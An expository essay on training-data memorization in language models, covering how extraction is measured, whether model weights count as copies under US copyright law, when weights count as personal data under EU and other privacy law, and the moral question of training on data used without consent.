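In their July 2026 paper on extractable memorization, Cooper and colleagues measured how the risk of mistaking ordinary prediction for memorization depends on the length of the continuation. They gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, half from before its training cutoff and half from after. With ten-token continuations, the model completed 7.54 percent of the older passages exactly, against a false-positive rate of 1.84 percent estimated from the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent successes could have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the false-positive rate came from a single passage whose text turned out to have been in the training data.

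This is why researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they accept it as evidence by itself. A shorter match needs a closer comparison. For the diagnosis, testers could enter the names of similar patients whose letters were not in the dataset. If the model gave the right diagnosis just as often for them, its answer about the first patient would not be evidence that it had memorized the letter.

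In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) disputes percentages that plaintiffs have wanted to cite in court. They come from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reports that three fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. The percentages count any match of five words or more, pooled from 100 outputs for every excerpt. Each prompt was a detailed summary of the excerpt, so it could supply many of the matching words. The study did not run the same procedure on books the models had never seen, which would have served as a control. In 24 of its 243 results, it reports coverage of 20 to 51 percent even though no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. Cooper accepts the longest passages, of up to about 460 words, as genuine extraction.

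Morris and colleagues argue more broadly that generating a text does not prove memorization, because users can prompt a model to produce almost anything, and a model can answer an addition problem it has never seen. Controls that use new text answer this objection fairly well, because a prompt that can elicit any text will also elicit new text, as when ChatGPT repeated the newly written *Star Trek* parody. Cooper and colleagues add that studies that found models completing "unseen" text had not accounted for near-duplicates in the training data.

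### Memorized passages that nobody can extract

The 2026 paper on extractable memorization also used controls to look for weaker signs of memorization. It paired each of four books in Llama's training data with a newer book by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. The researchers removed quotations of older works from the newer book, found the most predictable 50-token passage that remained, and used that passage's probability as the threshold for the older book. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

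By this standard the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and practically none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. Much of the memorized text would never appear in an output. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user would have to prompt the model 3 × 10²¹ times, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand prompts a second. With a more realistic 100,000 prompts per passage, a user could extract only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7 percent with small differences.

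To reconstruct a passage at that threshold, someone with the model and the preceding 50 tokens would need about 70 more bits, compared with roughly 1,600 bits for the plain text at four bytes per token. But some of that saving comes from the model's general command of English, and the evidence is weakest near the threshold. The comparison with a later book by the same author is also imperfect, because Llama was probably trained on reviews and summaries of *The Da Vinci Code*, which make its names and events easier to predict, but cannot have been trained on any about the later book. A stricter threshold reduces this concern. When the researchers raised it by a factor of 100,000, coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* was still 55.6 percent. Whether a trace that no user could turn back into text should count as a copy is a legal question.

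### What a failed extraction leaves open

A tester who gets nothing out of a model may have used too short a prompt. In their book study, Cooper and colleagues found that coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. The tester may also have required an exact match or looked only at the model's single most likely answer. With a commercial model, a refusal can hide what the weights contain, as it did with GPT-4.1.

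In *Kadrey*, Meta's defense benefited from an expert's failure to get more than about fifty words of any plaintiff's book out of Llama. Yet Llama 3.1 70B appears to have memorized nearly a third of one of those books, *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Both findings can be true because a model can retain hundreds of separate 37-word passages without being able to reproduce them as continuous text. A judge who saw only the expert's result would have a poor idea of what the weights contain.

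If the tests were thorough, a failure to extract a text is some evidence that the model retains little of it. Llama 3.1 70B yielded most of *Harry Potter* under the same procedure that found almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, so the model probably retains much less of the second book. Coverage of several books began to level off as prompts approached 800 tokens, which suggests that this method could not extract some passages however much context the model had. A failed test is weaker evidence for a poem that appeared on a single website, since a short poem offers little text to use as a prompt and there may be no comparable poem to serve as a control.

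## How easily a work must come out for the weights to count as a copy

Llama 3.1 70B reproduces the first *Harry Potter* book from a few words of its opening line. It has also memorized passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that no user could realistically get it to output. Copyright law has no settled rule for where between these two cases the weights start to count as a copy. The US Copyright Act dates from 1976, when people thought of a computer file as something that returns the same work every time. Lemley and Cooper note that no US court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it trained on. A Munich court found songs in two companies' models but set no minimum probability of output.

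### Counting attempts

Early extraction tests gave a yes-or-no answer. Researchers entered the beginning of a training passage, took the model's most likely token at each step, and checked whether the result matched the rest of the passage. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues show in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) that this method can miss memorized text. They gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a passage. The model's top choice was correct for the next 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token ranked second, so the output diverged from the passage there and never returned to it. When they instead drew at random from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2 percent chance of completing the passage exactly, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

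They therefore define extraction by the number of attempts it takes. A training item counts as extractable, for a chosen n and p, if n independent attempts with the same prompt produce it at least once with probability at least p. If q is the chance of success on one attempt, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The item is extractable when:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

For text, q is the product of the token probabilities. The table shows how quickly the number of attempts for a 50-token passage grows as those probabilities fall.

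| Probability of each token | Chance per attempt (q) | Attempts for a 50% chance of success | Attempts for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 1 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 9 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 135 | 580 |
| 0.8 | 0.0014% | about 48,600 | about 210,000 |

The formula also shows how much a test can depend on luck. Suppose q is 1 in 176, to match the largest number of prompts in *GEMA v Suno*. Then 176 attempts have about a 63 percent chance of producing the song at least once. Another tester repeating the experiment would have a 37 percent chance of getting nothing, and might tell a court in good faith that the song is not in the model. Cutting that risk to 5 percent would take 526 attempts. Testers who can see a language model's probabilities can calculate q from a single query instead of relying on luck. Hayes and colleagues checked this by also generating 1,000 outputs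 for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the two methods agreed.

They recommend no values for n and p because the acceptable risk depends on the material. A developer might tolerate easy extraction of a stock phrase but not of personal information. Even a credit card number that comes out once in many attempts is useful to a thief, who can check elsewhere whether it works. They suggest estimating how many queries an attacker could afford and limiting users to fewer. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a toolkit for privacy audits, uses the same measure. A court could use the measure to find out how hard a novel is to extract, but it would need some other basis for deciding how easy extraction must be for the weights to count as a copy.

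### The statute and the precedents

Lemley and Cooper looked for that basis in US copyright law and found little. The statute's definition of a copy contradicts itself. A copy is an object in which a work is fixed, and a work is fixed when someone embodies it in an object "by or under the authority of the author". Under a literal reading, an unauthorized copy is not a copy, so nobody could infringe by making one. Courts ignore the phrase in infringement cases. Lemley and Cooper conclude that judges cannot rely on the plain wording and may have to consider policy and the purpose of the law.

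They do take one requirement from the statute, that the computer must actually store the work and not merely have the potential to generate it. The closest precedents on objects that change between viewings concern a garden and video games.

In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), a federal appeals court held that a garden is not fixed because living plants change too much. Lemley and Cooper think the court went too far, since people plan gardens with blueprints and can largely reproduce them. The comparison with weights is weak in any case, because a garden changes, while a finished weights file stays the same and only the random choice of tokens varies.

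Players of a video game see different sequences of images depending on what they do, but courts have treated games as fixed because many of the sights and sounds recur. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the court went further and held that new map files for a game infringed the game's copyright, although they contained none of its images, because they instructed the computer to build new scenes from those images. But the images were already stored in the game, so the court did not have to decide whether a scene can be in a file before anyone generates it. Lemley and Cooper expect that a court would say no in the case of *No Man's Sky*, which generates planets, partly at random, as the player reaches them.

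### A test based on effort

In January 2026, Lemley was unsure whether a model that can output a book "contains" a copy or only a set of instructions for creating one on request, according to The Atlantic's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026). In the article published later that year, he and Cooper predict that courts will decide by function, treating a model as containing a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort.

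Under this test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, because a short prompt produces the whole text every time, but as far as current methods can show, it contains no copy of *Sandman Slim*. The hard cases are works that appear only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If one output in 1,000 is a passage from a novel, Lemley and Cooper argue that the other 999 were not already in the weights, since otherwise the model would store more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the model generated those 999 only when prompted, it seems wrong to say that it had stored the one that infringes. They compare such weights to a collection of ingredients rather than a finished product.

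This argument assumes that the 1,000 outputs are equally likely, but Lemley and Cooper themselves point out that they may not be. The memorized passage might have a probability of 1 in 1,000 while each alternative has a probability of 1 in 100 million. A user who generated 10,000 outputs would then see the memorized passage about ten times and almost nothing else more than once. The user could pick it out without owning the novel, which looks more like retrieving a stored text than combining ingredients.

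The number of attempts also depends on how tokens are chosen. Beam search, the method that produced the *Harry Potter* text, looks for the likeliest continuation overall. Even a passage with a probability of 0.1 percent may be the likeliest, and beam search will then often return it on the first run. Lemley and Cooper accept that this makes many weakly memorized works easy to extract, so their hard cases are the works that beam search misses.

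*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* similarly distinguishes between a hard drive that stores a file and one where someone has deleted it. An expert may still be able to reconstruct the deleted file using prior knowledge, invasive techniques and a lot of work. That is a good reason to discount extraction that takes similar skill, but beam search is a common method that requires no knowledge of the book.

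A court would also have to decide whether to measure effort by the passage or by the book. A thousand attempts at a 50-token passage generate 50,000 tokens, less text than most novels contain, and take a computer little time. If every passage took that many attempts, a 75,000-word novel would take about two million, and the user might need the real text to write each prompt. Under the test, the weights could therefore count as a copy of many passages but not of the novel. Since copying a substantial part of a work can infringe, as Lemley and Cooper acknowledge, the passages alone could make the developer liable.

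### Why its authors dislike the test

According to *Panel 5* (2026), a set of notes on a session at a Berkeley symposium in April 2026, Cooper "doesn't love the conclusion" but thinks the evidence supports it. One drawback is that whether weights count as a copy depends on the model, the work and the state of extraction research. A developer could release weights that nobody can extract a novel from, and find two years later that they count as a copy because a new method can extract it.

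Developers cannot easily check in advance either. Lemley and Cooper report that testing about 0.1 percent of the books in Books3 on Llama models took more than a year of GPU time, and Books3 is a small part of Llama's training data. Yet a copy in the weights would infringe even if no user ever saw the text, unless a defense such as fair use applied. A successful plaintiff could ask a court to order the model's destruction.

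Lemley and Cooper would prefer a law that covers only copies that reach people. The statute includes any object from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", and they suggest that Congress delete the word "reproduced". They expect this to exclude weights while covering infringing outputs. The change might not exclude weights in the strongest cases, because the definition would still include objects from which people can perceive a work with the aid of a machine, and anyone with suitable hardware can use Llama to read *Harry Potter*. Lemley and Cooper also worry that lobbying would make a revised act worse than the present one.

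Courts could reach a similar result by extending existing cases. Two federal appeals courts have held that a computer makes no fixed copy when it holds data for a few seconds while delivering it. Lemley and Cooper read these rulings as supporting a broader principle that the law should not treat an intermediate form of a work as a copy if nobody can perceive the work in that form. They concede that applying this principle to weights would extend current law. The short duration was central to those cases, but weights can last for years.

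Lemley has represented AI companies in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, although he had no clients as of July 2026. The proposed changes would help such companies. The prediction about current law is less favorable to them, because it implies that some existing models are probably copies of well-known books.

### Random text and the digits of pi

A common objection to finding copies in weights is that, if the possibility of an output were enough, a program that types random letters would be a copy of every book, since it would eventually produce them all. The same could be said of Microsoft Word, which can display any novel that someone types, or of the digits of pi.

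Lemley and Cooper reply that anyone who wanted the text would have to supply it. Cooper and Grimmelmann answered Cowen's toothpick joke in much the same way.

A program that picks each token evenly from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 1 in 10²⁵⁰ chance of producing a particular 50-token passage. Singling out that passage among all the possible outputs takes about 830 bits, as many as it takes to specify the 50 tokens directly, so the program contributes nothing. If a model that has memorized the book containing the passage gives it a probability of 0.1 percent, about 10 bits are enough, because the prompt and the weights supply the rest.

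The objection is stronger if it uses a capable language model that has never seen the book instead of a random program, because ordinary English is fairly predictable. But in the tests on books published after a model's training, even the most predictable passages had a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁶. A passage with a probability of 0.1 percent is ten trillion times more likely, and general knowledge of English cannot explain a gap that large.

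So the objection shows why a probability above chance should not be enough for a legal copy, though it fails to show that extraction is just chance. A passage with a probability of 10⁻¹² is well above chance, so the model has probably memorized it, but a user drawing outputs at random would need a trillion attempts on average to see it. If no better procedure can find the passage, it is hard to say that anyone can perceive or reproduce the work from the weights. An effort test can exclude this passage even if the model memorized it.

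### Filters, long prompts and public release

A filter that blocks passages from known books doesn't change the weights, but Lemley and Cooper suggest that it could still matter under the *de minimis* rule, which excuses trivial copying. Courts have applied the rule to artworks that appear briefly or out of focus in the background of a film, even when the whole work is visible. A copy of a book in the weights might be trivial in the same sense if users can hardly ever get the text past a filter. No court has accepted this argument for a hidden copy, and Lemley and Cooper cite a study of *de minimis* cases which found that the defense usually fails.

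The film comparison is also imperfect because an out-of-focus artwork stays out of focus in every print of the film, while the developer's staff can run the model without the filter. It makes more sense to treat a filtered model as containing the same copies as an unfiltered one, and to consider the filter when deciding whether those copies are excused, as Judge Alsup did in *Bartz*.

A long quoted prompt raises another problem, since the user has supplied part of the work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proposes a standard for separating the user's contribution from the model's, based on clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible program without seeing the original code. The standard compares a user's chance of copying a work in real life with the chance in a hypothetical clean room, where the work has not influenced the model. For small limits β and κ chosen in advance,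 training meets the standard if every user whose chance of copying is at most β in the clean room has a chance of at most κ in real life.

If someone pastes in a chapter and asks the model to repeat it, the training is not to blame, because that person would copy the chapter in the clean room too. But someone who types a novel's opening words would almost never reproduce the rest in the clean room. The paper proves that differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much any single item can affect the model, meets the standard if the developer first removes duplicates of copyrighted material from the dataset.

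A long prompt makes extraction less useful, even though the rest of the output still comes from the weights. A reader who needs the book to extract it gains little from the model, which makes the model a poor substitute for the book and helps the developer's fair use defense. Needing a long prompt also counts against treating the weights as a copy under Lemley and Cooper's test, at least if the user has to keep supplying text from the book. If the model can continue from its own output, as Llama did with *Harry Potter*, the user only has to supply the beginning.

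After a public release, users can run the model without the filter and make as many attempts as they like. If a court measured effort by what ordinary users must do, a file could become a copy on the day its developer published it. The statutory definition supports a different measure, because it depends on what a machine can recover from the object, regardless of who operates the machine. On that reading, the file was already a copy before release if the developer's own engineers could easily extract the book.

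Release affects how many copies exist, so an open-weight developer may face larger damages than a company that keeps the same file on its own servers. Lemley and Cooper think this makes little sense as policy, since they see no reason why the way developers distribute open models should make them more problematic. Their criticism is fair for a model from which nobody can extract more than scattered phrases. But release is more problematic when a model has heavily memorized a book, because once people have the file, the developer can no longer add a filter, limit the number of attempts to extract the text, or withdraw the file.

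## When a model counts as personal data

Unlike copyright law, EU data protection law has a general standard for how much effort to take into account. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if it relates to someone who is identified, or whom the holder or anybody else could identify by "means reasonably likely to be used". If weights meet this definition, everyone who stores or runs them needs a legal basis, and the people concerned can ask for access, correction or erasure. Otherwise, the GDPR does not apply to the file.

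### Means reasonably likely to be used

Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. A medical record relates to the patient through its content. A taxi company may collect location data only to plan routes, but the data relates to the drivers if it also shows when they take breaks. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, and this doesn't require a name. In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB gives the example of a street where several people wear black suits and several walk dogs, but only one does both.

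Data can be anonymous even if some risk of identification remains, as long as the risk is insignificant. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a risk is insignificant if identification is practically impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labor, or is against the law. The EDPB's draft limits reliance on these exceptions. A company that lacks the skill to attack a model may be able to hire someone who can. A legal ban counts for little if there is evidence that people ignore it, and the EDPB does not treat a ban in a contract as a legal ban. It also warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify the people in the data. The developer of an open-weight model therefore can't make the weights anonymous just by adding a license term against extracting personal data.

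### Hamburg's argument from tokens

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models never store personal data. Its argument starts from the way a model processes text. A typical tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these pieces tells us anything about her. The model learns that "Mü" is followed more often by "ller" than by "he" (as in "Mühe", the German word for effort), which is a fact about German and not about Mia Müller.

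The authority then compared tokens with the information in earlier Court of Justice cases, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these pointed to a particular person or to something connected with them. The authority argued that tokens and the learned relationships between them don't do this, so they don't relate to anyone, and a holder's means of identifying people don't matter.

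The HmbBfDI knew that researchers had extracted personal information from models, but it doubted that this proved the models stored it. An output can match the training data by coincidence. Attacks require expertise, checking the results requires access to the original data, and getting around a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. The authority concluded that storing a model is not processing personal data, and that people can assert their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. It still required developers to have a legal basis for training on personal data.

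If the token argument were right, ordinary digital records would not be personal data either. A hospital's computer stores the name "Mia Müller" as a series of character codes, each of which also appears in countless unrelated files, but the patient record is still personal data. Its status depends on whether someone can recover the combination. The "Mü" example also uses an unusually short context. After "Mia Müller was born on", a model may give one date a very high probability, which no general fact about German would explain.

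One recoverable record is enough for a file to contain personal data, even though the authority was right that no key restores a model's whole training set as it would an encrypted file. The objection about effort has also weakened since 2024, because Cooper and colleagues did not have to defeat any safeguards when they tested open-weight models. Short personal facts are harder to test for than books, but the person concerned may be able to check one without the original dataset, as Mia Müller could with her own birthday.

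Other German authorities and courts have taken a different view. The federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich court rejected a similar argument that the model's parameters contain no distinct record of song lyrics. Pesch (2025) reports that, according to two independent sources, Hamburg's authority explicitly gave up its position at a hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. The Cologne court refused to stop that training in May 2025.

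### The two likelihoods in Opinion 28/2024

Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB in September 2024 whether a model trained on personal data is always, sometimes or never personal data itself, because national authorities had no common position. The EDPB's response, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), came in December and covers all AI models trained on personal data, not just language models.

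Some models can never be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data from the training set. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice and a model designed to answer questions about specific people in its training data. For other models, authorities have to decide case by case, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if the developer did not intend it. A model counts as anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into the training:

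- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
- that someone could obtain it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

The words "for every person" make this a strict test. A model that has memorized nothing about 999,999 people but reveals one other person's diagnosis is not anonymous. An average memorization rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is anonymous.

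An output filter can reduce only the second likelihood. Authorities may accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one that anyone can download. They should still consider whether outsiders might get hold of the internal model.

### What the developer has to show

Under the GDPR, a developer must be able to show that its model is anonymous, whereas in copyright the owner has to prove that the model contains the work. The EDPB expects records of how the developer chose its data sources, what personal data it removed, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy. The records should also cover who tested the model, when and how, which attacks they tried, and what they found. The ratio of training data to parameters is also relevant.

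None of this is conclusive, because a model that withstands one type of attack may fail against another. If an authority cannot confirm from the records that the developer took effective measures, it can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data from the model.

France's regulator, the CNIL, turned the opinion into a procedure for developers, which it announced in July 2025 (CNIL, 2025). The English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (CNIL, 2026), lists signs that a model may have memorized personal data, including names and exact birth dates in the training data, rare or duplicated records, and fine-tuning on personal data. In most cases, the developer will then have to test the model with attacks, starting with the easiest.

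One of the CNIL's examples is a model that predicts the risk of lung cancer from air pollution. Patients from underrepresented areas stand out in the data, so an attacker might work out from the model's scores whether one of them has cancer. In another example, a hospital takes a language model trained on public web data and fine-tunes it on medical reports. Simple queries extract some of the web data but none of the reports. The hospital can either assume the reports are just as easy to extract or run stronger attacks to find out. The result affects how strict its safeguards have to be.

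The CNIL assesses the model and the system around it separately. If a model contains personal data but a company runs it behind an interface, and neither ordinary users nor attackers can realistically obtain the data or the weights, use of the system may fall outside the GDPR, though the weights on the company's servers remain personal data. The company has to test the system's resistance to extraction by attacking the system itself.

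As with Lemley and Cooper's effort test for copyright, a new extraction method can change a model's status. According to the CNIL, if someone extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the developer must treat this as a possible data breach and, if it puts people at risk, notify the CNIL within 72 hours. The developer may not be liable if its original analysis was sound and nobody could have foreseen the new method, but in serious cases the CNIL may still require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

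### The United Kingdom and California

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has said since 2020 that AI models can contain personal data. Some, such as nearest-neighbor programs, do so by design. In December 2024, responding to a consultation on generative AI, the ICO rejected developers' claim that their models do not store personal data. It said that a model may embed training data in a form that people can retrieve, especially if the developer releases the model openly, but that it needed more research on when this happens.

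For anonymisation in general, the ICO uses a "motivated intruder" test. The intruder is reasonably competent and has access to public sources, but is not presumed to have hacking skills or to commit crimes. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, the abilities of cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies may matter, depending on the circumstances. A model could therefore pass the British test more easily than the European one.

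AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended California's consumer privacy act to list the formats in which personal information can exist. The list includes AI systems "capable of outputting personal information", alongside paper documents and encrypted files. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* quotes the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who found it "fascinating that anyone would contend" that models do not store private data.

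The amendment rules out Hamburg's argument that a model's format prevents it from containing personal information, but it does not establish that a given model contains information about a given person. The act also excludes much publicly available information, and its right to deletion covers only what a business collected from the consumer. The act may therefore do little for a Californian whose details a developer scraped from a public website.

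### One file in different hands

The Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* made it clearer that the status of data depends on who holds it. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on possible compensation. It sent some comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. According to the CJEU's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying the people concerned. The court also found that the SRB had to tell people it would share their comments, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data and depends on what the collector knows.

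Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records that use codes instead of names, and the model memorizes that patient 4417 has epilepsy. The table shows how the ruling and the EDPB's draft guidelines would apply to four holders of the same weights.

| Holder | Ability to identify the patient | Likely status of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Has the list that matches codes to names | Personal data |
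| A contractor that runs the model for the hospital | Has no list | Personal data, because the hospital's abilities count |
| A university doing independent research | Has no realistic way to get the list | Possibly anonymous |
| Anyone who downloads the weights after a public release | May recognize the patient from other details | Personal data if such recognition is realistic |

Weights are less likely to be personal data for one holder but not another when the model has memorized information under someone's real name. The law firm VISCHER (2024) describes memorized personal data as pseudonymised, with the prompt as the key. The comparison is useful, but Deloitte could not simply guess the SRB's codes, whereas anybody who has heard of Mia Müller can type her name. So two companies with the same weights will usually have the same key. A user who can use only a filtered chatbot may be in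 a different position.

The EDPB's draft guidelines also make it less likely that the same weights are personal data for one holder but not for another. If the university is reasonably likely to pass the weights to someone who may be able to identify the patient, the weights become personal data for the university too. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can usually pass it on, so this rule would tend to give every copy the same status.

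The European Commission had proposed a narrower definition of personal data in November 2025, in a package of changes to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed text, information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The university could then treat the weights as anonymous even if it planned to share them. A website that offers models for download could try the same argument, but it would fail for any information that the website's own staff could get from a model by typing in a name. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the change.

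### Models trained unlawfully

Whether weights are personal data also affects what happens if the developer had no right to use the training data. The EDPB considered three situations in its 2024 opinion.

If a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data and the weights retain that data, its later use of the model may also be unlawful as a result. Companies that train models often rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent but does require weighing the company's interest against the rights of the people concerned. The unlawful training counts against the developer in that weighing. If an authority orders the developer to delete the unlawfully used data, the developer can't keep using that data within the model.

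If another company deploys the model, it has to make its own checks. It should look at where the data came from, whether there was a data breach, and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. The greater the risk to the people in the data, the more thorough the checks should be. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not accept such a declaration as conclusive. Hamburg's authority had held the developer alone responsible for unlawful training. The EDPB's position is much better for the patient whose hospital letter leaked after a break-in, because a company that knows about the break-in can't avoid responsibility by buying the finished model.

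If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of later use. The EDPB thus rejects inheritance by origin for the use of the model. An authority can still respond to the unlawful training with measures such as a fine, erasure of the dataset and, if proportionate, erasure of the model. It should consider how serious the violation was, how much personal data it involved, and whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

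Much of this depends on whether developers may scrape personal data from the web. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) say that legitimate interest can cover scraping, but not automatically. A company can generally rely on legitimate interest if it uses only text people have clearly made public, respects copyright opt-outs and limits memorization, but not if it collects voice recordings for a voice generator and takes no steps against misuse. People who post on a site that blocks scrapers can't reasonably expect a developer to scrape their posts.

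Processing health data is prohibited unless an exception applies. But the EDPB thinks a Court of Justice ruling on search engines may help developers who collect such data by accident. They would have to filter it out beforehand, delete whatever they find later, test whether it can be extracted from the model and block outputs that reveal it. In the longer term they should consider unlearning, although the EDPB accepts that nobody can yet easily delete personal data from a trained model. This reasoning might help a developer that accidentally scraped the patient's letter, but not one that knowingly used leaked letters.

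These guidelines and the ones on anonymisation are still drafts. The EDPB accepted comments on the web scraping guidelines until 30 October 2026, and Berlin's data protection authority gives the same deadline for the anonymisation guidelines (Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, 2026). Regulators have already started to investigate particular models. In April 2025, for example, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into the use of public posts on X to train the Grok models.

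### A birth date, right or wrong

Suppose a sports club once published a list of members on its website, including Jana Brandt, born on 14 March 1987. She is not a public figure. The page ended up in a model's training data, and a user now asks the model when she was born.

If the model gives Jana's correct date of birth, that answer is personal data. Whether the weights are also personal data depends on how the model arrived at the date. A first name can suggest a person's approximate age, so suppose a guess could narrow the date to a ten-year period, or about 3,650 possible days. A tester who asked about 36,500 people would get about ten correct dates by luck, so a few correct answers prove little. But if the model gives Jana's date in 40 percent of its answers, luck is not a plausible explanation.

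The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation suggest ways to settle the matter. Ideally, testers trace how the model produced the date. Otherwise, they can compare the model with one trained without any record of Jana. If the developer has deleted the dataset, it can try to show that the answer could have come from general knowledge. That might work for her probable age, but it is unlikely to work for the exact date.

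In another of the EDPB's examples, someone tries to infer the salaries of all employees in a large organisation. The method works for only one employee, and nobody can tell which one, so it doesn't identify anybody. This reasoning doesn't necessarily extend to a model that gets a few birth dates right and thousands wrong, because people with access to the weights can see the probability of each date. A date with a probability of 40 percent stands out from guesses spread over thousands of days. A model can give a wrong date a high probability, but the EDPB requires only enough confidence to distinguish the person and treat them differently.

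Now suppose the model outputs that Jana was born on 3 May 1985. This statement is false, but it is still personal data because it is about an identifiable person. The model may have memorized an error on the club's page, or it may have generated a date that no source gives for her.

| How the model arrived at the date | Are the weights personal data about Jana? | What is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
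| Memorized the correct date | Yes | Accurate personal data |
| Memorized an error from the page | Yes, and inaccurate | Inaccurate personal data |
| Guessed correctly | No, as far as the date is concerned | Personal data that happens to be accurate |
| Guessed wrongly | No, as far as the date is concerned | Inaccurate personal data |

The answers about guesses follow the draft guidelines of 2026. The EDPB's 2024 opinion was less clear, telling authorities to check that no output relates to people whose data the developer used in training. If that is read literally, a random guess about Jana would count against the model's anonymity because she was in the dataset, but the same guess about a sister who wasn't in it would not. Comparing the model with one trained without Jana's record is the better test, because the result depends on what the weights hold about her.

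The difference also determines what Jana can ask for. In its web scraping guidelines, the EDPB applies the GDPR's accuracy principle to any personal data that a model is expected to output, so she can object to a wrong date either way. Hamburg's authority would also let her demand a correction from whoever runs the chatbot. But correcting the chatbot's answer doesn't change the weights, so another company that runs the same model may repeat the mistake. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but could not correct the date.

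If the weights contain the date, Jana also has rights against the developer and against other companies that hold the weights and could identify her. She may have to help them find the date. *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* reports the French regulator's view that a developer cannot currently identify a person in a model's parameters without additional information. If the date was only a guess, the weights contain no date to erase, and the practical remedy is to stop the chatbot from giving birth dates for private individuals.

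## Whether a wrong done in collecting data carries over morally to the model

Under EU data protection law, a developer that trained a model on unlawfully collected data may still be free to run it if the weights contain no personal data. Whether the developer owes anything to the people whose data it took is a separate, moral question, as is whether a company that downloads the finished model takes on part of that obligation. Most of the arguments concern inheritance by origin.

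### Consent given for something else

Artists who protest against image generators often call them theft. In *AI Art is Theft*, the philosopher Goetze (2024) argues that the accusation is true in the sense that developers steal artists' labor. Other senses of theft fit less well. Copying a picture from the web doesn't deprive the artist of it, as stealing a painting would. Image models sometimes output near-copies of training images, which users could pass off as their own, but too rarely for this to be the main complaint. Goetze's account draws on John Locke's argument that people own their labor and therefore what they make with it. On this account, a developer that trains on pictures without permission is like a thief who bakes a cake with a farmer's stolen grain and has no right to the cake, despite the work of baking it.

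Artists also learn from each other's pictures without asking, but Goetze argues that this isn't theft, because artists share their work expecting other people to study it and take inspiration from it. That expectation doesn't cover companies that collect billions of pictures to train a model, so in Goetze's view the companies needed explicit consent. Goetze compares this to social media, where people share personal details to keep up with friends and the platform uses them to target advertising.

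This answer depends partly on what people accept. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports a survey in which 90 percent of the public and 64 percent of practitioners opposed letting companies train on copyrighted material without explicit consent, while 4 percent of the public and 31 percent of practitioners were in favor. That is good evidence that no permissive custom exists now, but weaker evidence of what a photographer expected in 2012. People who post pictures today may well know that companies scrape them and still not agree to it.

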